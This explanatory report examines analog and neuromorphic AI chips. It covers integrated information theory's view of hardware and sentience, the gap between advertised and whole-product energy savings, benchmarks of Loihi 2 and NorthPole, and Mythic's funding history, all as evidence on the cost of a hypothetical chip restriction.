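# The commercial record of analog and neuromorphic AI chips, and what it says about the cost of restricting them to avoid AI sentience

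## What are analog and neuromorphic chips, and why might a rule on AI sentience restrict them?

Analog and neuromorphic chips run AI models by different physical means from the digital processors in ordinary computers and data centres. An analog chip represents numbers as continuous quantities, such as voltages and currents, while a digital chip uses strings of ones and zeros. A neuromorphic chip is partly modelled on the brain, usually by dividing the work among many small units that send one another brief signals. Companies such as Mythic, BrainChip and Rain AI have tried to build businesses around these chips, mostly by promising to run AI with less energy, and governments have funded a good deal of the underlying research.

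Some theories of consciousness make sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, depend on a machine's physical hardware and not on its program. Under the best known of these, integrated information theory (IIT), ordinary digital computers are the safe choice for avoiding sentience, while it is an open question whether brain-like hardware could be sentient. Someone who took IIT seriously and wanted to avoid creating sentient AI might therefore restrict analog and neuromorphic chips and leave the rest of the industry alone. The cost would depend on what these chips are good for, and their commercial record is some of the best evidence on that.

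### One sum on three chips

Most of the computation in running a neural network is multiplying inputs by stored numbers, called weights, and adding up the results. For example, with inputs 2, 0 and 1 and weights 3, 5 and 4, the result is 2×3 + 0×5 + 1×4 = 10. A large language model does billions of these multiplications for every word it produces.

A digital accelerator, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU), keeps the weights in memory as the binary numbers 011, 101 and 100. It fetches each weight, multiplies it by its input and adds the product to a running total, which goes to 6, stays at 6 because the second product is zero, and ends at 10. The answer is exact, and every working copy of the chip will give the same one. A real GPU does thousands of these sums in parallel. Fetching the weights takes time and energy, and much of the case for the alternatives is that they avoid it. Digital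 in-memory computing moves data a shorter distance by doing the same binary arithmetic in or beside the memory.

Analog in-memory computing avoids moving the weights from memory to a processor. It stores each weight as the electrical conductance of a memory cell, say 3, 5 and 4 microsiemens, and the inputs arrive as voltages of 0.2, 0 and 0.1 volts. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals voltage times conductance, so the three cells pass 0.6, 0 and 0.4 microamps. These currents add up to 1.0 microamp on a shared wire, and a converter at the end of the wire turns that into the number 10. The multiplication and addition happen at once, where the weights are stored. The drawback is lower precision. If the first cell has drifted from 3 to 3.2 microsiemens, the wire carries 1.04 microamps and the answer comes out as 10.4.

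An event-based neuromorphic chip can do the sum with pulses, or "spikes". The input of 2 sends two spikes, the input of 0 sends none and the input of 1 sends one. A receiving unit, which acts as a neuron, adds the matching weight to its total whenever a spike arrives, so the total rises to 3, then 6, then 10. The weight of 5 is never used because its input sends no spikes. If the unit's threshold is 10, it then sends a spike to other units and resets to zero. Some event-based designs transmit only changes instead. In these, the unit keeps its total of 10, and if the third input later rises from 1 to 2, a single message adds another 4. Most of such a chip can sit idle while it processes video from a camera pointed at an empty corridor.

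Spiking networks don't require analog circuits. A unit's running total can be stored as a charge on a capacitor or as a binary number in a counter, and engineers have built both. Three of the best-known neuromorphic systems, IBM's TrueNorth, Intel's Loihi and the University of Manchester's SpiNNaker, are digital, while Heidelberg University's BrainScaleS imitates neurons with analog circuits. An analog in-memory chip can also run an ordinary image-recognition network without imitating the brain in any other way. People often use "analog" and "neuromorphic" interchangeably, and a rule about sentience that confused the two could be expensive.

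Many of these chips do share a lasting link between a physical part and its job. Derek Shiller (2026), in *Neuromorphic Hardware and the Prospect of AI Enbrainment*, calls this property "enbrainment". A system has it to the degree that the same pieces of hardware carry out the same parts of its algorithm over time, and do so for that system alone. Brains have a fair amount of it, while a GPU in a data centre has very little, because its circuits may handle one layer of a network now and another user's request a moment later, and different parts of a single chatbot reply may run on different processors. In TrueNorth, Loihi and SpiNNaker, each small processor works from settings in its own local memory, so it largely keeps its role. In the example above, an engineer could point to the analog cell that is the weight of 5, whereas on the GPU the weight is a pattern stored at whatever memory address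 it occupies at the time.

For the arithmetic this makes no difference, and all three chips arrive at 10. For IIT it may make all the difference.

### IIT's verdict on computers

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and his collaborators developed IIT. They start from features they think every experience has: it exists for its subject, and it is specific, unified, structured and has definite borders. From these they infer what a physical system must be like to support experience. They conclude that a conscious system must causally affect itself as a whole, beyond what its parts do separately.

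To apply the test, one treats a system as a set of units that are each on or off, and records how likely each state is to lead to each other state. Then one looks for the way of cutting the system apart that disturbs those causal relations least. If some cut changes nothing, the system is really several things that happen to sit next to each other. The set of units that best withstands its own gentlest cut is a "complex", the only kind of thing that can have an experience, and Φ (phi) measures how much irreducible causal structure the complex has. More Φ means more consciousness. (Recent versions of the theory use a separate quantity, a small φ, for the cutting test and keep the capital letter for the total.)

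The program a machine runs plays no part in this procedure. Tononi and Koch (2015), in *Consciousness*, explain that a network whose signals travel only from input to output has zero Φ, because the later layers do not affect the first and the last layer does not affect the earlier ones. Yet for any network with feedback loops, one can build a larger one-way network that gives nearly the same outputs for the same inputs, at least over a limited number of steps. Two machines could therefore behave alike while only one had any experience. Tononi and Koch find support for this in the human cerebellum, which holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Its circuits consist of small modules that work largely independently of one another, and people who lose most of it move clumsily and slur their speech but do not complain of being less conscious. This fits IIT well, but evidence from one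 brain region is far from a test on machines.

Tononi and Koch conclude that digital computers "would experience next to nothing", even while running a faithful simulation of a human brain. Similarly, they argue, a computer that simulates a giant star's gravity does not bend space-time around itself. The computer is a physical object with its own causal structure, but they suspect that this structure would break down into a great many tiny complexes, because each element in a digital circuit connects to only a few others.

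In 2015 that was only a suspicion. Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, tested it by calculation in a very small case, designing a basic stored-program computer made of on-off units to simulate a system of four such units. *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) gives the figures. The computer has 117 units and reproduces the original system's sequence of states exactly, taking eight updates for each step. The four-unit system forms a single complex, with a Φ that is high for its size. The computer as a whole scores zero on the cutting test and breaks into 24 small complexes, none with a Φ above 6. When the researchers had the computer simulate a different four-unit system with a substantially different causal structure, the computer's own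 causal structure stayed simple and stereotyped. Grouping its components into larger blocks did not change the conclusion.

It is unclear how far a result about 117 units applies to larger systems. The team argues that it extends to conventional computers in general because their causal interactions pass through bottlenecks, which remain when memory or programs are added. That is reasonable, but a GPU with tens of billions of transistors differs from the toy system, and Tononi and Koch accept that nobody can in practice determine Φ precisely for a realistic system. The reasoning is also not obvious to outsiders. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), a survey of objections to digital consciousness, recounts that the philosopher David Chalmers publicly asked why, on IIT, a conventional computer could not be conscious.

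Brain-like hardware, by contrast, could be conscious according to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), which states as a general principle that a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural one would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Koch has gone further in public. According to the abstract of a talk by Koch in *Is a Turing test for intelligence equivalent to a Turing test for consciousness?*, building human-level consciousness "requires neuromorphic computer architectures". In an interview reported in Futurism's *Man Over Machine*, Koch told people who want to know whether an AI is conscious to look at the computer chip.

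Marshall and colleagues more cautiously suggest that neuromorphic systems might support a large complex with high Φ, because they lack the central bottlenecks that fragment an ordinary computer. But without those bottlenecks, the shortcuts that made the earlier calculation feasible are unavailable. In 2025 they were still only proposing to analyze a neuromorphic computer, possibly BrainScaleS, and they allowed that it might have negligible causal structure.

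Under IIT, then, what matters is a chip's physical feedback and integration, not whether it is analog or neuromorphic. An analog array through which current flows one way, from inputs to outputs, seems harmless by Tononi and Koch's argument, and a neuromorphic chip made of conventional digital logic may well fragment as other digital machines do. The latest versions of IIT also require a system to have some indeterminism of its own, and Marshall and colleagues plan to add controlled randomness to their models for that reason. A noisy analog circuit might meet this requirement better than a digital one that engineers have made as predictable as they can. This is only a guess, but it is the nearest thing in the theory to a reason for worrying about analog hardware as such.

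### The functionalist reply

Many researchers who think about AI consciousness reject the premise that the physical medium matters. Findlay and colleagues define computational functionalism as the thesis that performing the right kind of computation is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness, whatever the medium. Marshall and colleagues, who oppose this view, describe it as the dominant assumption in the current discussion. By contrast, *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a critical discussion of IIT, calls the theory a particularly strong form of anti-functionalism, since it would deny consciousness to a human-level AI on a conventional computer however the AI was organised and whatever it did.

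If the functionalists are right, a hardware restriction would protect no one, because a network that would suffer on a neuromorphic chip would also suffer on GPUs, though it might run more slowly and use more electricity. The restriction might even do harm if developers came to regard the permitted chips as certified safe and stopped checking what ran on them.

Much of the dispute is about whether consciousness is more like gravity or addition. Tononi and Koch point out that a simulated star has no gravitational pull. Simulated addition, however, still produces a real sum, as when all three chips above reached a total of 10. Functionalists think having an experience is more like addition. No experiment on a chip can currently settle this, because the two sides can agree on everything the chip does and still disagree about whether it is conscious.

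*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of consciousness by the level of description each treats as critical. Computation is one level, and intrinsic causal structure, the focus of IIT, is another. The paper's illustrative probabilities that current language models have the capacity for consciousness range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending largely on which level is given more weight. Chandaria and colleagues warn against reading that range as an empirical estimate. The expected benefit of a hardware restriction shrinks in proportion to one's doubts about IIT and related theories.

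These related views do not all agree on which hardware could be conscious. Shiller points out that some functionalists have their own reasons to care about hardware. An old objection to functionalism is that, if you map the steps of a program onto physical events creatively enough, the molecules in a wall could count as running a word processor. One natural way to block this is to require that each part of the computation have its own dedicated physical part, a requirement that GPUs meet poorly. Johannes Kleiner (2024), in *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, argues that functionalism implies that consciousness is a "mortal computation", the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's term for a computation that depends so heavily on one piece of hardware that it can't be copied to another. Digital chips are designed to make copying easy, so Kleiner's argument also implies that they would be the safer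 kind, while an analog chip that had learned to work around its own defects might not be safe.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) ties consciousness to being a living organism. He thinks that conscious AI is unlikely on current trajectories but becomes more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things. A rule based on this view would presumably restrict lab-grown neurons well before any silicon chip.

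### A hypothetical rule and its price

The hardware restriction is best taken as hypothetical. Tononi and Koch derive no limits on hardware from their theory, and Marshall and colleagues discuss how people should treat conscious machines but not which machines anyone may build. The restriction would be a rule, based on IIT, that limits the manufacture or use of chips whose physical design might support sentience. It could range from a licence for large installations to an outright ban, and the costs would differ accordingly.

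The cost of such a rule to society is the forgone value, which is the benefit of the restricted chips beyond that of the best permitted substitutes, rather than the restricted chips' total sales. Suppose a camera maker buys a million restricted chips a year at $10 each. The best permitted chip costs $11 and draws slightly more power, which adds $1 per camera for a bigger battery. A ban would eliminate $10 million of sales, but society would lose about $2 million a year, provided that prices roughly follow what the chips cost to make. If a permitted chip did the job equally well for the same money, the forgone value would be zero, even if the ban badly hurt the company that made the restricted one.

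Sales can also understate the loss from a restriction. If no permitted chip could run a medical implant for long enough on its battery, patients would lose the implant, which might be worth far more to them than the few dollars the chip cost. Money that investors have already spent on a restricted technology should not count toward that loss, since it is gone with or without a rule.

The future value of these chips is harder to judge. A chip that is uncompetitive today may outperform all its rivals in fifteen years if its makers solve the precision problem or if AI models change in a way that suits it. For that reason alone, keeping the technology alive has some value, which economists call option value. A rule would remove most of that value if it stopped research and small production runs, but might preserve nearly all of it if it applied only to very large systems.

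## How much energy do these chips save in a complete product?

Makers of analog chips advertise that their chips use 20 to 100 times less energy than digital ones. A saving of about 25 times is credible for the multiplication alone. For a complete card, with memory, control circuits and everything else that draws power, a better guess is three to six times, and for some uses the saving disappears. The value lost by restricting these chips depends on the figure for the complete card, because customers pay for all the power a product uses.

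### Where the saving comes from

Arithmetic accounts for a small part of the energy a digital chip uses. Chen, Chen and Verma (2026), in *IMC-CLINIC*, cite a digital circuit that uses 0.39 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to multiply two 8-bit numbers and add the result to a total. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024) assumes that moving one bit across one link inside a chip takes 0.25 picojoules. At that rate, moving an 8-bit weight across one link takes 2 picojoules, about five times as much as the arithmetic. Fetching the weight from a separate memory chip takes even more.

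An analog array avoids moving the weights by multiplying and adding inside the memory, as in the three-cell example earlier. A full-size array is a grid in which each row wire carries one input and each column wire adds up the currents from its cells. The adding needs no separate operation because the current leaving a wire equals the sum of the currents entering it (Kirchhoff's current law). A grid of 512 rows and 32 columns, the size that Chen and colleagues simulate, does 16,384 multiplications in one step.

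Some analog chips add up charge instead of current. The start-up EnCharge AI does this with small metal capacitors. Its chief executive, Naveen Verma, who co-wrote *IMC-CLINIC*, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that these capacitors are more robust than semiconductor devices. Factories can make them nearly identical, which reduces noise in the sum.

The figure of 25 times comes from a test chip of this kind that achieved the equivalent of 128 trillion operations per second per watt (TOPS per watt), against 5 for the digital circuit above, at the same voltage and in a similar manufacturing process. The chip's designers reported 8,161 TOPS per watt for 1-bit operations. Chen and colleagues divided this by 64 to get 128, because multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes 8 × 8 one-bit products.

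### What takes it back

The first energy overhead is the converter at the end of each column. *SimSkip* (2026) models one 8-bit conversion at 1.93 picojoules, about as much energy as five digital multiply-adds. For a sum of only three products, like 2×3 + 0×5 + 1×4, the converter alone would use more energy than computing the whole sum digitally. In a column of 512 weights, the same conversion adds less than 0.004 picojoules per product.

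Long columns therefore save energy, but they are also less precise. The largest possible total grows in proportion to the number of rows, while the spread of typical totals grows only with the square root of that number. With 512 rows, typical totals occupy roughly one twenty-third of the range the converter must cover, so most of its levels go unused.

A finer converter helps but uses more energy. When random noise limits precision, each extra bit takes about four times the power, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026). *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) gives the energy of a conversion as (k₁N + k₂4ᴺ)V², where N is the effective number of bits, V is the supply voltage, and k₁ and k₂ are constants derived from data on existing converters. An extra bit therefore adds little energy at low precision, where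 the first term dominates, but much more at high precision, where the second term does.

Chen and colleagues simulated what this does to Llama 3.2 3B, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training). The original model averaged 65% on seven tests of reading, science and common sense, where guessing would get about 36%. An 8-bit digital version did just as well. The analog version scored 62% with 10-bit converters, 58% with 9-bit ones and 42% with 8-bit ones. The analog scores include the benefit of the team's new method for fitting the numbers into the converter's range. Without it, the 9-bit version was barely better than guessing. Adding random noise of 0.4 of a converter step to the improved 9-bit version lowered its score from 58% to 42%.

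Chips that store weights as conductances have a further problem, because their cells vary and drift. Microchip's press release *Mythic Selects memBrain Technology from Silicon Storage Technology* (2026) describes a flash memory cell that stores up to 8 bits, or 256 levels, and passes a current of less than 10 nanoamps. If the levels are evenly spaced, neighbouring ones differ by less than 0.04 nanoamps, and Microchip promises that the cell will hold its data for ten years. Variation and drift are easier to manage when running a finished model than when training one. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that fixed weights let an operator calibrate the chip once for many runs, whereas training keeps changing the weights and is more sensitive to errors.

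Work done outside the analog array also uses energy, and improving the array's multiplication does not reduce it. In the design that *SMART-AIMC* (2026) analyses, the analog part performs 829 billion operations and the rest of the system performs 69 billion. That remaining 8% of the operations uses more than half of the energy at every converter precision considered. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) similarly reports that buffers and internal wiring dominate the energy use of a small image-recognition system.

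### The EN100, watt by watt

EnCharge's EN100 is a good test case because the company has published figures for both the processor cores and the whole card. The laptop version delivers 200 TOPS at 8.25 watts, or about 24 TOPS per watt. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) compares this with Verma's figure of 150 TOPS per watt for matrix multiplication alone, which Verma says is 15 to 30 times better than digital.

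At 150 TOPS per watt, the multiplication would use 1.33 of the card's 8.25 watts, and everything else would use the other 6.92 watts. A digital card with the same overheads would compare as follows.

| | EN100 | Digital, multiplication 15 times worse | Digital, multiplication 30 times worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 1.33 W | 20 W | 40 W |
| Everything else | 6.92 W | 6.92 W | 6.92 W |
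| Whole card | 8.25 W | 26.92 W | 46.92 W |
| Power relative to EN100 | 1 | 3.3 | 5.7 |

So an advantage of 15 to 30 times shrinks to between three and six times. Better analog circuits would barely change this, because the card would reach only 29 TOPS per watt even if the multiplication took no power.

Some of the calculation's assumptions are generous and some are doubtful. The 150 is Verma's figure for publicly reported chips and may not apply to the EN100. The card may not reach its peak speed at its rated power. The calculation also assumes equal overheads, but a digital card's could be lower because it needs no converters, or higher because it has to move more weights around. EnCharge AI's *EN100* page lists the processor cores at "up to 40 TOPS/W", which implies that the cores use about 5 watts and the rest of the card uses 3.25. If so, more than half of the overhead is in the cores.

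A digital product on sale suggests that the lower end of the range is more realistic. CNX Software's *Radxa AICore DX-M1M M.2 2242 low-power AI module delivers 25 TOPS* (2026) describes a complete digital module that draws 3 watts, or about 8 TOPS per watt. The EN100's rating is three times better. In the table's pessimistic column, digital circuits get only 5 TOPS per watt on multiplication alone, which this module beats with all its overheads included. The ratings for both products are peak figures rather than results on a shared task, but EnCharge hasn't published any such result. The company claims up to 20 times better performance per watt than its competitors but, as Peddie notes, names no workload for that ratio.

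### Waiting for memory

For a chatbot on a laptop, even a threefold saving may be optimistic. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip needs every weight for each token. Analog arrays are too small to hold a large model, so the chip has to read the weights from ordinary memory. The EN100 can read 68 gigabytes per second. A model with 7 billion parameters at 8 bits occupies 7 gigabytes, and Peddie calculates that this limits the card to about 10 tokens per second.

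Each token takes about 14 billion operations, so generating 10 tokens per second uses about 0.14 of the card's 200 TOPS. The multipliers would be idle more than 99.9% of the time, and a digital card with the same memory would generate text just as fast.

Analog chips can save more energy when they use each weight more times before loading the next. While reading a prompt, a chip can process many tokens in each pass through the weights, and a prompt of about 1,500 tokens would keep the EN100's multipliers busy for the whole pass. A server can also share each pass among many users. Chen and colleagues argue that AI agents are making such workloads more common because they read long histories before they act. That is plausible, and it favours analog chips, though mostly in servers and long-context work.

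Keeping the whole model in the array would remove the bottleneck, but only small models fit. Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026) describes a new design, the MLX300, that holds 64 million 4-bit parameters and has a target efficiency of 50 to 80 TOPS per watt. A 7-billion-parameter model would need about 110 of these chips.

### Mythic's hundredfold claim

The largest claimed savings are for Mythic's analog chips, which are built around flash memory. *Mythic raises $125M to break through AI's power wall*, a post by Mythic's investor DCVC, says the chips reach up to 120 TOPS per watt, roughly 100 times better than top GPUs when memory transfers are counted. It describes these as measured results from production chips. Microchip, which supplies the memory cells for Mythic's next generation of chips, wrote in March 2026 only that those chips "are targeted to be" up to 100 times more efficient.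 Neither source specifies the GPU, the task or the accuracy.

DCVC also says that GPUs spend 90% of their energy on moving data. If so, a chip that eliminated all data movement would use a tenth of the energy. To use a hundredth, it would also have to cut the remaining tenth by a factor of ten. If analog multiplication takes a 25th of the energy, it would use 0.4% of the GPU's total, leaving 0.6% for converters, buffers and control. This might be possible for a small model that fits entirely on the chip, but the EN100's figures suggest a much smaller saving for a complete card.

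Using a GPU as the baseline also exaggerates Mythic's advantage. A customer who could no longer buy an analog chip for a camera or a drone would choose something like the Radxa module instead. Even if a finished Mythic product achieved 120 TOPS per watt, it would be only about 14 times as efficient as that module.

### When spikes are cheap

An event-based chip does almost no work for a unit that sends no spike, so its energy saving depends on how rarely the units fire. *Sustainable AI* (2025) models AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and finds that a spiking version uses less energy than a non-spiking one when there are fewer than about 0.4 spikes per connection. With a single time step, that means fewer than two in five connections carry a spike. If the network spread its inputs over four steps and a tenth of its units fired in each, it would reach that limit, and it would also have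 to update its units four times.

Spiking networks also replace multiplications with additions, but this usually doesn't save much energy. *All in one timestep* (2025) cites an estimate that those operations account for 1% of the energy in a spiking version of another image network, VGG16. *STEP* (2025) models a spiking version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. It finds that the spiking version uses slightly less energy for computing than an ordinary low-precision transformer, but more in total once memory access is included. However, *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* finds that spiking networks would be the better choice in many more cases if transporting spikes took less energy.

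### Measurements on real tasks

Measurements of complete analog systems running language models are hard to find. *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a demonstration of ALBERT, a compact language model, on an analog chip, but the Llama scores above are simulations, and EnCharge has released no language-model benchmark. The most informative measurements are for Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's NorthPole, but both chips are digital, so the results are weak evidence about analog circuits. They save energy by keeping memory close to the arithmetic and, in Loihi 2's case, by skipping zeros.

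*Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (Pierro, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) compares Loihi 2 with a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia GPU board for edge devices, at removing background noise from speech. The audio arrives in frames 8 milliseconds apart. The team, most of them at Intel, reported a headline energy saving of 149 times for Loihi 2, but their results range from Loihi 2 using 1,200 times less energy than the Jetson to using 32 times more.

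| How the chips ran | Loihi 2 | Jetson | Lower energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One frame at a time, full speed | 13 µJ per frame | 15,724 µJ | Loihi 2, 1,200 times |
| Same, Jetson takes ten frames at once | 13 µJ per frame | 1,936 µJ | Loihi 2, 149 times |
| Live audio, one frame at a time | 1,128 µJ per frame | 36,528 µJ | Loihi 2, 32 times |
| Live audio, Jetson takes ten frames at once | 1,128 µJ per frame | 3,720 µJ | Loihi 2, 3 times |
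| Recorded 30-second clips, one at a time | 186 mJ per clip | 1,513 mJ | Loihi 2, 8 times |
| Recorded clips, Jetson takes 256 at once | 186 mJ per clip | 5.9 mJ | Jetson, 32 times |

The live rows, which the team calculated from measured power, are the relevant ones for a hearing aid or a phone call. Loihi 2 processes a frame in 0.076 milliseconds, then waits almost 8 milliseconds for the next, and this idling uses nearly 99% of its energy. The threefold figure probably makes Loihi 2 look worse than it should, because collecting ten frames takes 80 milliseconds and the standard for this task allows a total delay of 40. But the Jetson ran 32-bit arithmetic, and Pierro and colleagues accept that a better-optimised version could narrow the gap. The two networks removed noise about equally well before the team converted one to Loihi 2's integer arithmetic, which reduced its quality somewhat.

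Other tests of Loihi 2 show that the measured energy saving depends heavily on the set-up. In *A Complete Pipeline for deploying SNNs with Synaptic Delays on Loihi 2* (2025), processing many samples together cut the Jetson's energy per sample by a factor of up to 20. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 used much less energy than a GPU but was slower. It counts only dynamic energy, which excludes the power a chip draws when idle. *Sigma-Delta Neural Network Conversion on Loihi 2* (2025) compares the power of the Loihi 2 chip alone with that of the Jetson's whole system-on-chip, and states that this is not a like-for-like comparison.

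Loihi 2 has a smaller lead on language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes running a 370-million-parameter model, designed to avoid matrix multiplication, across 24 chips. The model used 405 millijoules per token, while two conventional models of similar size on a Jetson used 719 and 785 at best. It also generated text almost three times as fast. An estimate from a single chip had been 59 millijoules, about a seventh of the 24-chip figure, which shows the risk of extrapolating from small prototypes, although the team expects to close much of the gap. The 405 millijoules also exclude the layers that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers. The model designed for Loihi 2 was also less capable than one of the Jetson's models, from the Qwen family, averaging about 40% on six language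 tests compared with 51%.

IBM's NorthPole keeps all of a model's weights in memory on the chip. *Breakthrough low-latency, high-energy-efficiency LLM inference performance using NorthPole* (Appuswamy, Debole and colleagues, 2024) reports running a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 NorthPole cards, which together drew 672 watts and produced 28,356 tokens per second. Per watt, the cards produced 72.7 times as many tokens per second as an Nvidia H100 serving a single user, the fastest-responding GPU set-up tested. They produced 2.2 times as many per watt as the most efficient GPU set-up, an Nvidia L4 serving 64 requests at once, though each L4 user waited 46 milliseconds per token, compared with one millisecond on NorthPole.

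The model scored 29% on a coding test when run on NorthPole, close to the original model's 30% on a GPU. The energy comparison is rougher. The team could not measure how GPU power changed with the number of requests, so it used one figure throughout, which may understate the efficiency of a lightly loaded GPU. NorthPole also used less precise numbers in its arithmetic. But it was made with an older manufacturing process than any of the GPUs, so a version made with a current process might do better.

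*A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports a later test that included the servers' power. An 8-billion-parameter model ran on 84 cards in six servers and matched the original model's accuracy, averaging 56.8 against 56.4 on 19 benchmarks. The system generated 10,341 tokens per second while drawing 10.0 kilowatts, or about one joule per token. At the paper's budget of 50 watts per card, the cards would account for 4.2 kilowatts, and the servers' own processors, fans and power losses for the other 5.8.

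## What happened to Mythic and other makers of analog in-memory chips?

Mythic, the best-known maker of analog in-memory chips, has raised about $300 million since 2012 and ran out of money once. It does not publish its revenue. Three other companies, EnCharge, TetraMem and Sagence, have no known volume sales. Only Syntiant has sold millions of AI chips, and it did so after replacing its original analog design with a digital one.

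### Mythic's first chips

Mike Henry and Dave Fick founded Mythic in 2012 under the name Isocline, according to Caproasia's *United States AI Processing Unit Company Mythic Raised $125 Million*. They built their design on flash memory, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Each flash cell holds one weight as an adjustable resistance, as in the earlier three-cell example. Mythic unveiled its first product, the M1108, in November 2020, eight years after its founding. By then it had raised more than $85 million.

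The M1108 had good specifications. Electronic Design's *Startup Rolls Out Analog Compute-in-Memory Chip for AI* (2020) gives its peak speed as 35 TOPS at about 4 watts. Nvidia's Xavier AGX, a small computer module for robots and cameras, had a peak speed of 32 TOPS at 10 to 30 watts. On these peak ratings the M1108 was roughly three to eight times as efficient, though Mythic advertised ten times. It could store more than 110 million weights, enough for the image-recognition networks of the day, so a camera maker could leave out the separate memory chip. It was also cheap to make, because Mythic used an old 40-nanometre process. WikiChip Fuse's *Mythic Rolls Out M1000-Series Analog AI Accelerators; Raises $70M Along The Way* put its price at around a thirtieth of the Xavier's, but cautioned that the comparison was uneven because the Xavier included general-purpose processors and other features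 that the M1108 lacked.

The M1108 was too big for many of the products Mythic was targeting. Makers of small devices wanted a 22-by-30-millimetre plug-in card, and the chip didn't fit on one. Seven months after launching the M1108, Mythic announced a cut-down version, the M1076, with a peak speed of 25 TOPS at three to four watts.

In May 2021, Mythic raised $70 million to pay for mass production, in a round led by BlackRock and Hewlett Packard Enterprise. AIwire's *With $70M in New Series C Funding, Mythic AI Plans Mass Production* (2021) noted that the company had not reported any sales revenue, nine years after its founding. Tim Vehling, who ran its product and business development, said that makers of surveillance cameras, drones and industrial equipment were interested but that Mythic had no customers to announce.

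The expected production date kept slipping. In December 2020, industry analysts expected mass production in the second half of 2021. SiliconANGLE's *Mythic, maker of energy-efficient analog chips for AI, raises $70M* (2021) reported that in May 2021 Vehling spoke of first production shipments by the end of the year. In June, the target for the M1076 was the end of 2021 or early 2022, and neither chip was shipping yet, according to AIwire's *Mythic AI Targets the Edge AI Market* (2021).

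Mythic was still preparing for growth that autumn. Vision Systems Design's *Mythic Adds Two Silicon Valley Veterans to Its Leadership Team* reports that Mythic had hired a finance chief who had just taken the chip company Inphi through a $10 billion sale, and a new head for its fast-growing software team. A year later, Mythic had run out of money. Manners (2022), in *Mythic strapped for cash*, quotes a LinkedIn post by Ty Garibay, the vice-president of engineering, who was then looking for a job. Garibay wrote that Mythic "ran out of runway with the investors before we could get to revenue".

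### Why the money ran out

The $70 million had lasted about 18 months. If Mythic spent all of it in that time, it was spending almost $4 million a month, which is plausible for a company with more than 110 employees and a chip to put into production. At a profit of, say, $20 per chip, Mythic would have needed to sell about 200,000 chips a month to cover its spending, and it had not announced any customers.

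Timing explains much of this. A maker of cameras or drones usually needs a year or more to design a new chip into a product, test it and start production. Customers who received their first samples of the M1076 in July 2021 would probably not have placed large orders before late 2022, even if they liked it. Mythic had already lost more than half a year by starting with a chip of the wrong size.

There is little evidence that the analog circuits were to blame. Prospective customers had working chips to test, and Mythic later reported that the M1076 could detect objects in full high-definition video within 33 milliseconds per frame. But the published speeds don't show whether the chip was accurate enough for those customers, or whether it was worth the trouble of adopting unfamiliar software from a small supplier. Garibay's remark implies that revenue was coming but investors lost patience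 first. An engineering chief would be inclined to think so, and no customer had publicly committed to buying in volume.

Mythic's chip also lost its efficiency lead during the delay. The digital Radxa module from the previous section has the same 25-TOPS rating as the M1076 and draws 3 watts, while Mythic specified just under 5 watts for its M1076 cards on typical workloads. The Radxa module came out five years later, which shows how little time a start-up has to turn an efficiency advantage into sales. Because of that gap, the comparison doesn't prove that Mythic's chip was bad in 2021.

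### Rescue and a second large round

Four months after Garibay's post, Mythic (2023) announced that three existing investors and two new ones had rescued it with $13 million. Fick, who had been chief technology officer, became chief executive of the now smaller company and promised a next-generation chip, the M2000.

The same announcement said the M1076 was already shipping to "high-profile customers like Lockheed Martin". That is hard to reconcile with Mythic's failure to reach revenue by the previous November. Most likely, Lockheed Martin took small quantities for testing. It was also not a fully independent customer, because it had been an investor in Mythic since at least 2020.

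Mythic (2024) then appointed another chief executive, Taner Ozcelik, who had founded Nvidia's automotive business, and Fick returned to the technology job. Eighteen months later Mythic (2025) announced a $125 million round led by its long-standing investor DCVC. Honda and Lockheed Martin also took part. The company said it had completely rebuilt its architecture, software and strategy.

Mythic has raised about $303 million, based on the $178 million total it gave after the rescue plus the new $125 million round. SiliconANGLE's *Compute-in-memory chip startup Mythic raises $125M round* (2025) gives "more than $175 million" with the new round included, which looks like the old total carried over by mistake. Mythic first put its 2021 round at $70 million and later at $75 million, but both announcements give the same $165.2 million total through that round, so the difference doesn't affect the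 sum.

No reliable figure for Mythic's revenue is public. The company says it has analog silicon in production and that the US Department of Defense and large carmakers have validated it, but validation is a test and may not lead to an order. In August 2026, Mythic was inviting visitors to its homepage to "evaluate" its M1 chip. DCVC's pictures of the first-generation chip give its speed as 25 TOPS, so the M1 appears to be the 2021 M1076 under a shorter name.

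### A digital partner

The largest technical change is that Mythic now presents analog multiplication as one half of a product. Ozcelik told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that the drawback of analog is that "you can't do everything on it". The analog part only multiplies matrices. Ozcelik said that this is 95% of the problem, and that a digital processor had to handle the other 5% without wasting the energy that the analog part saves.

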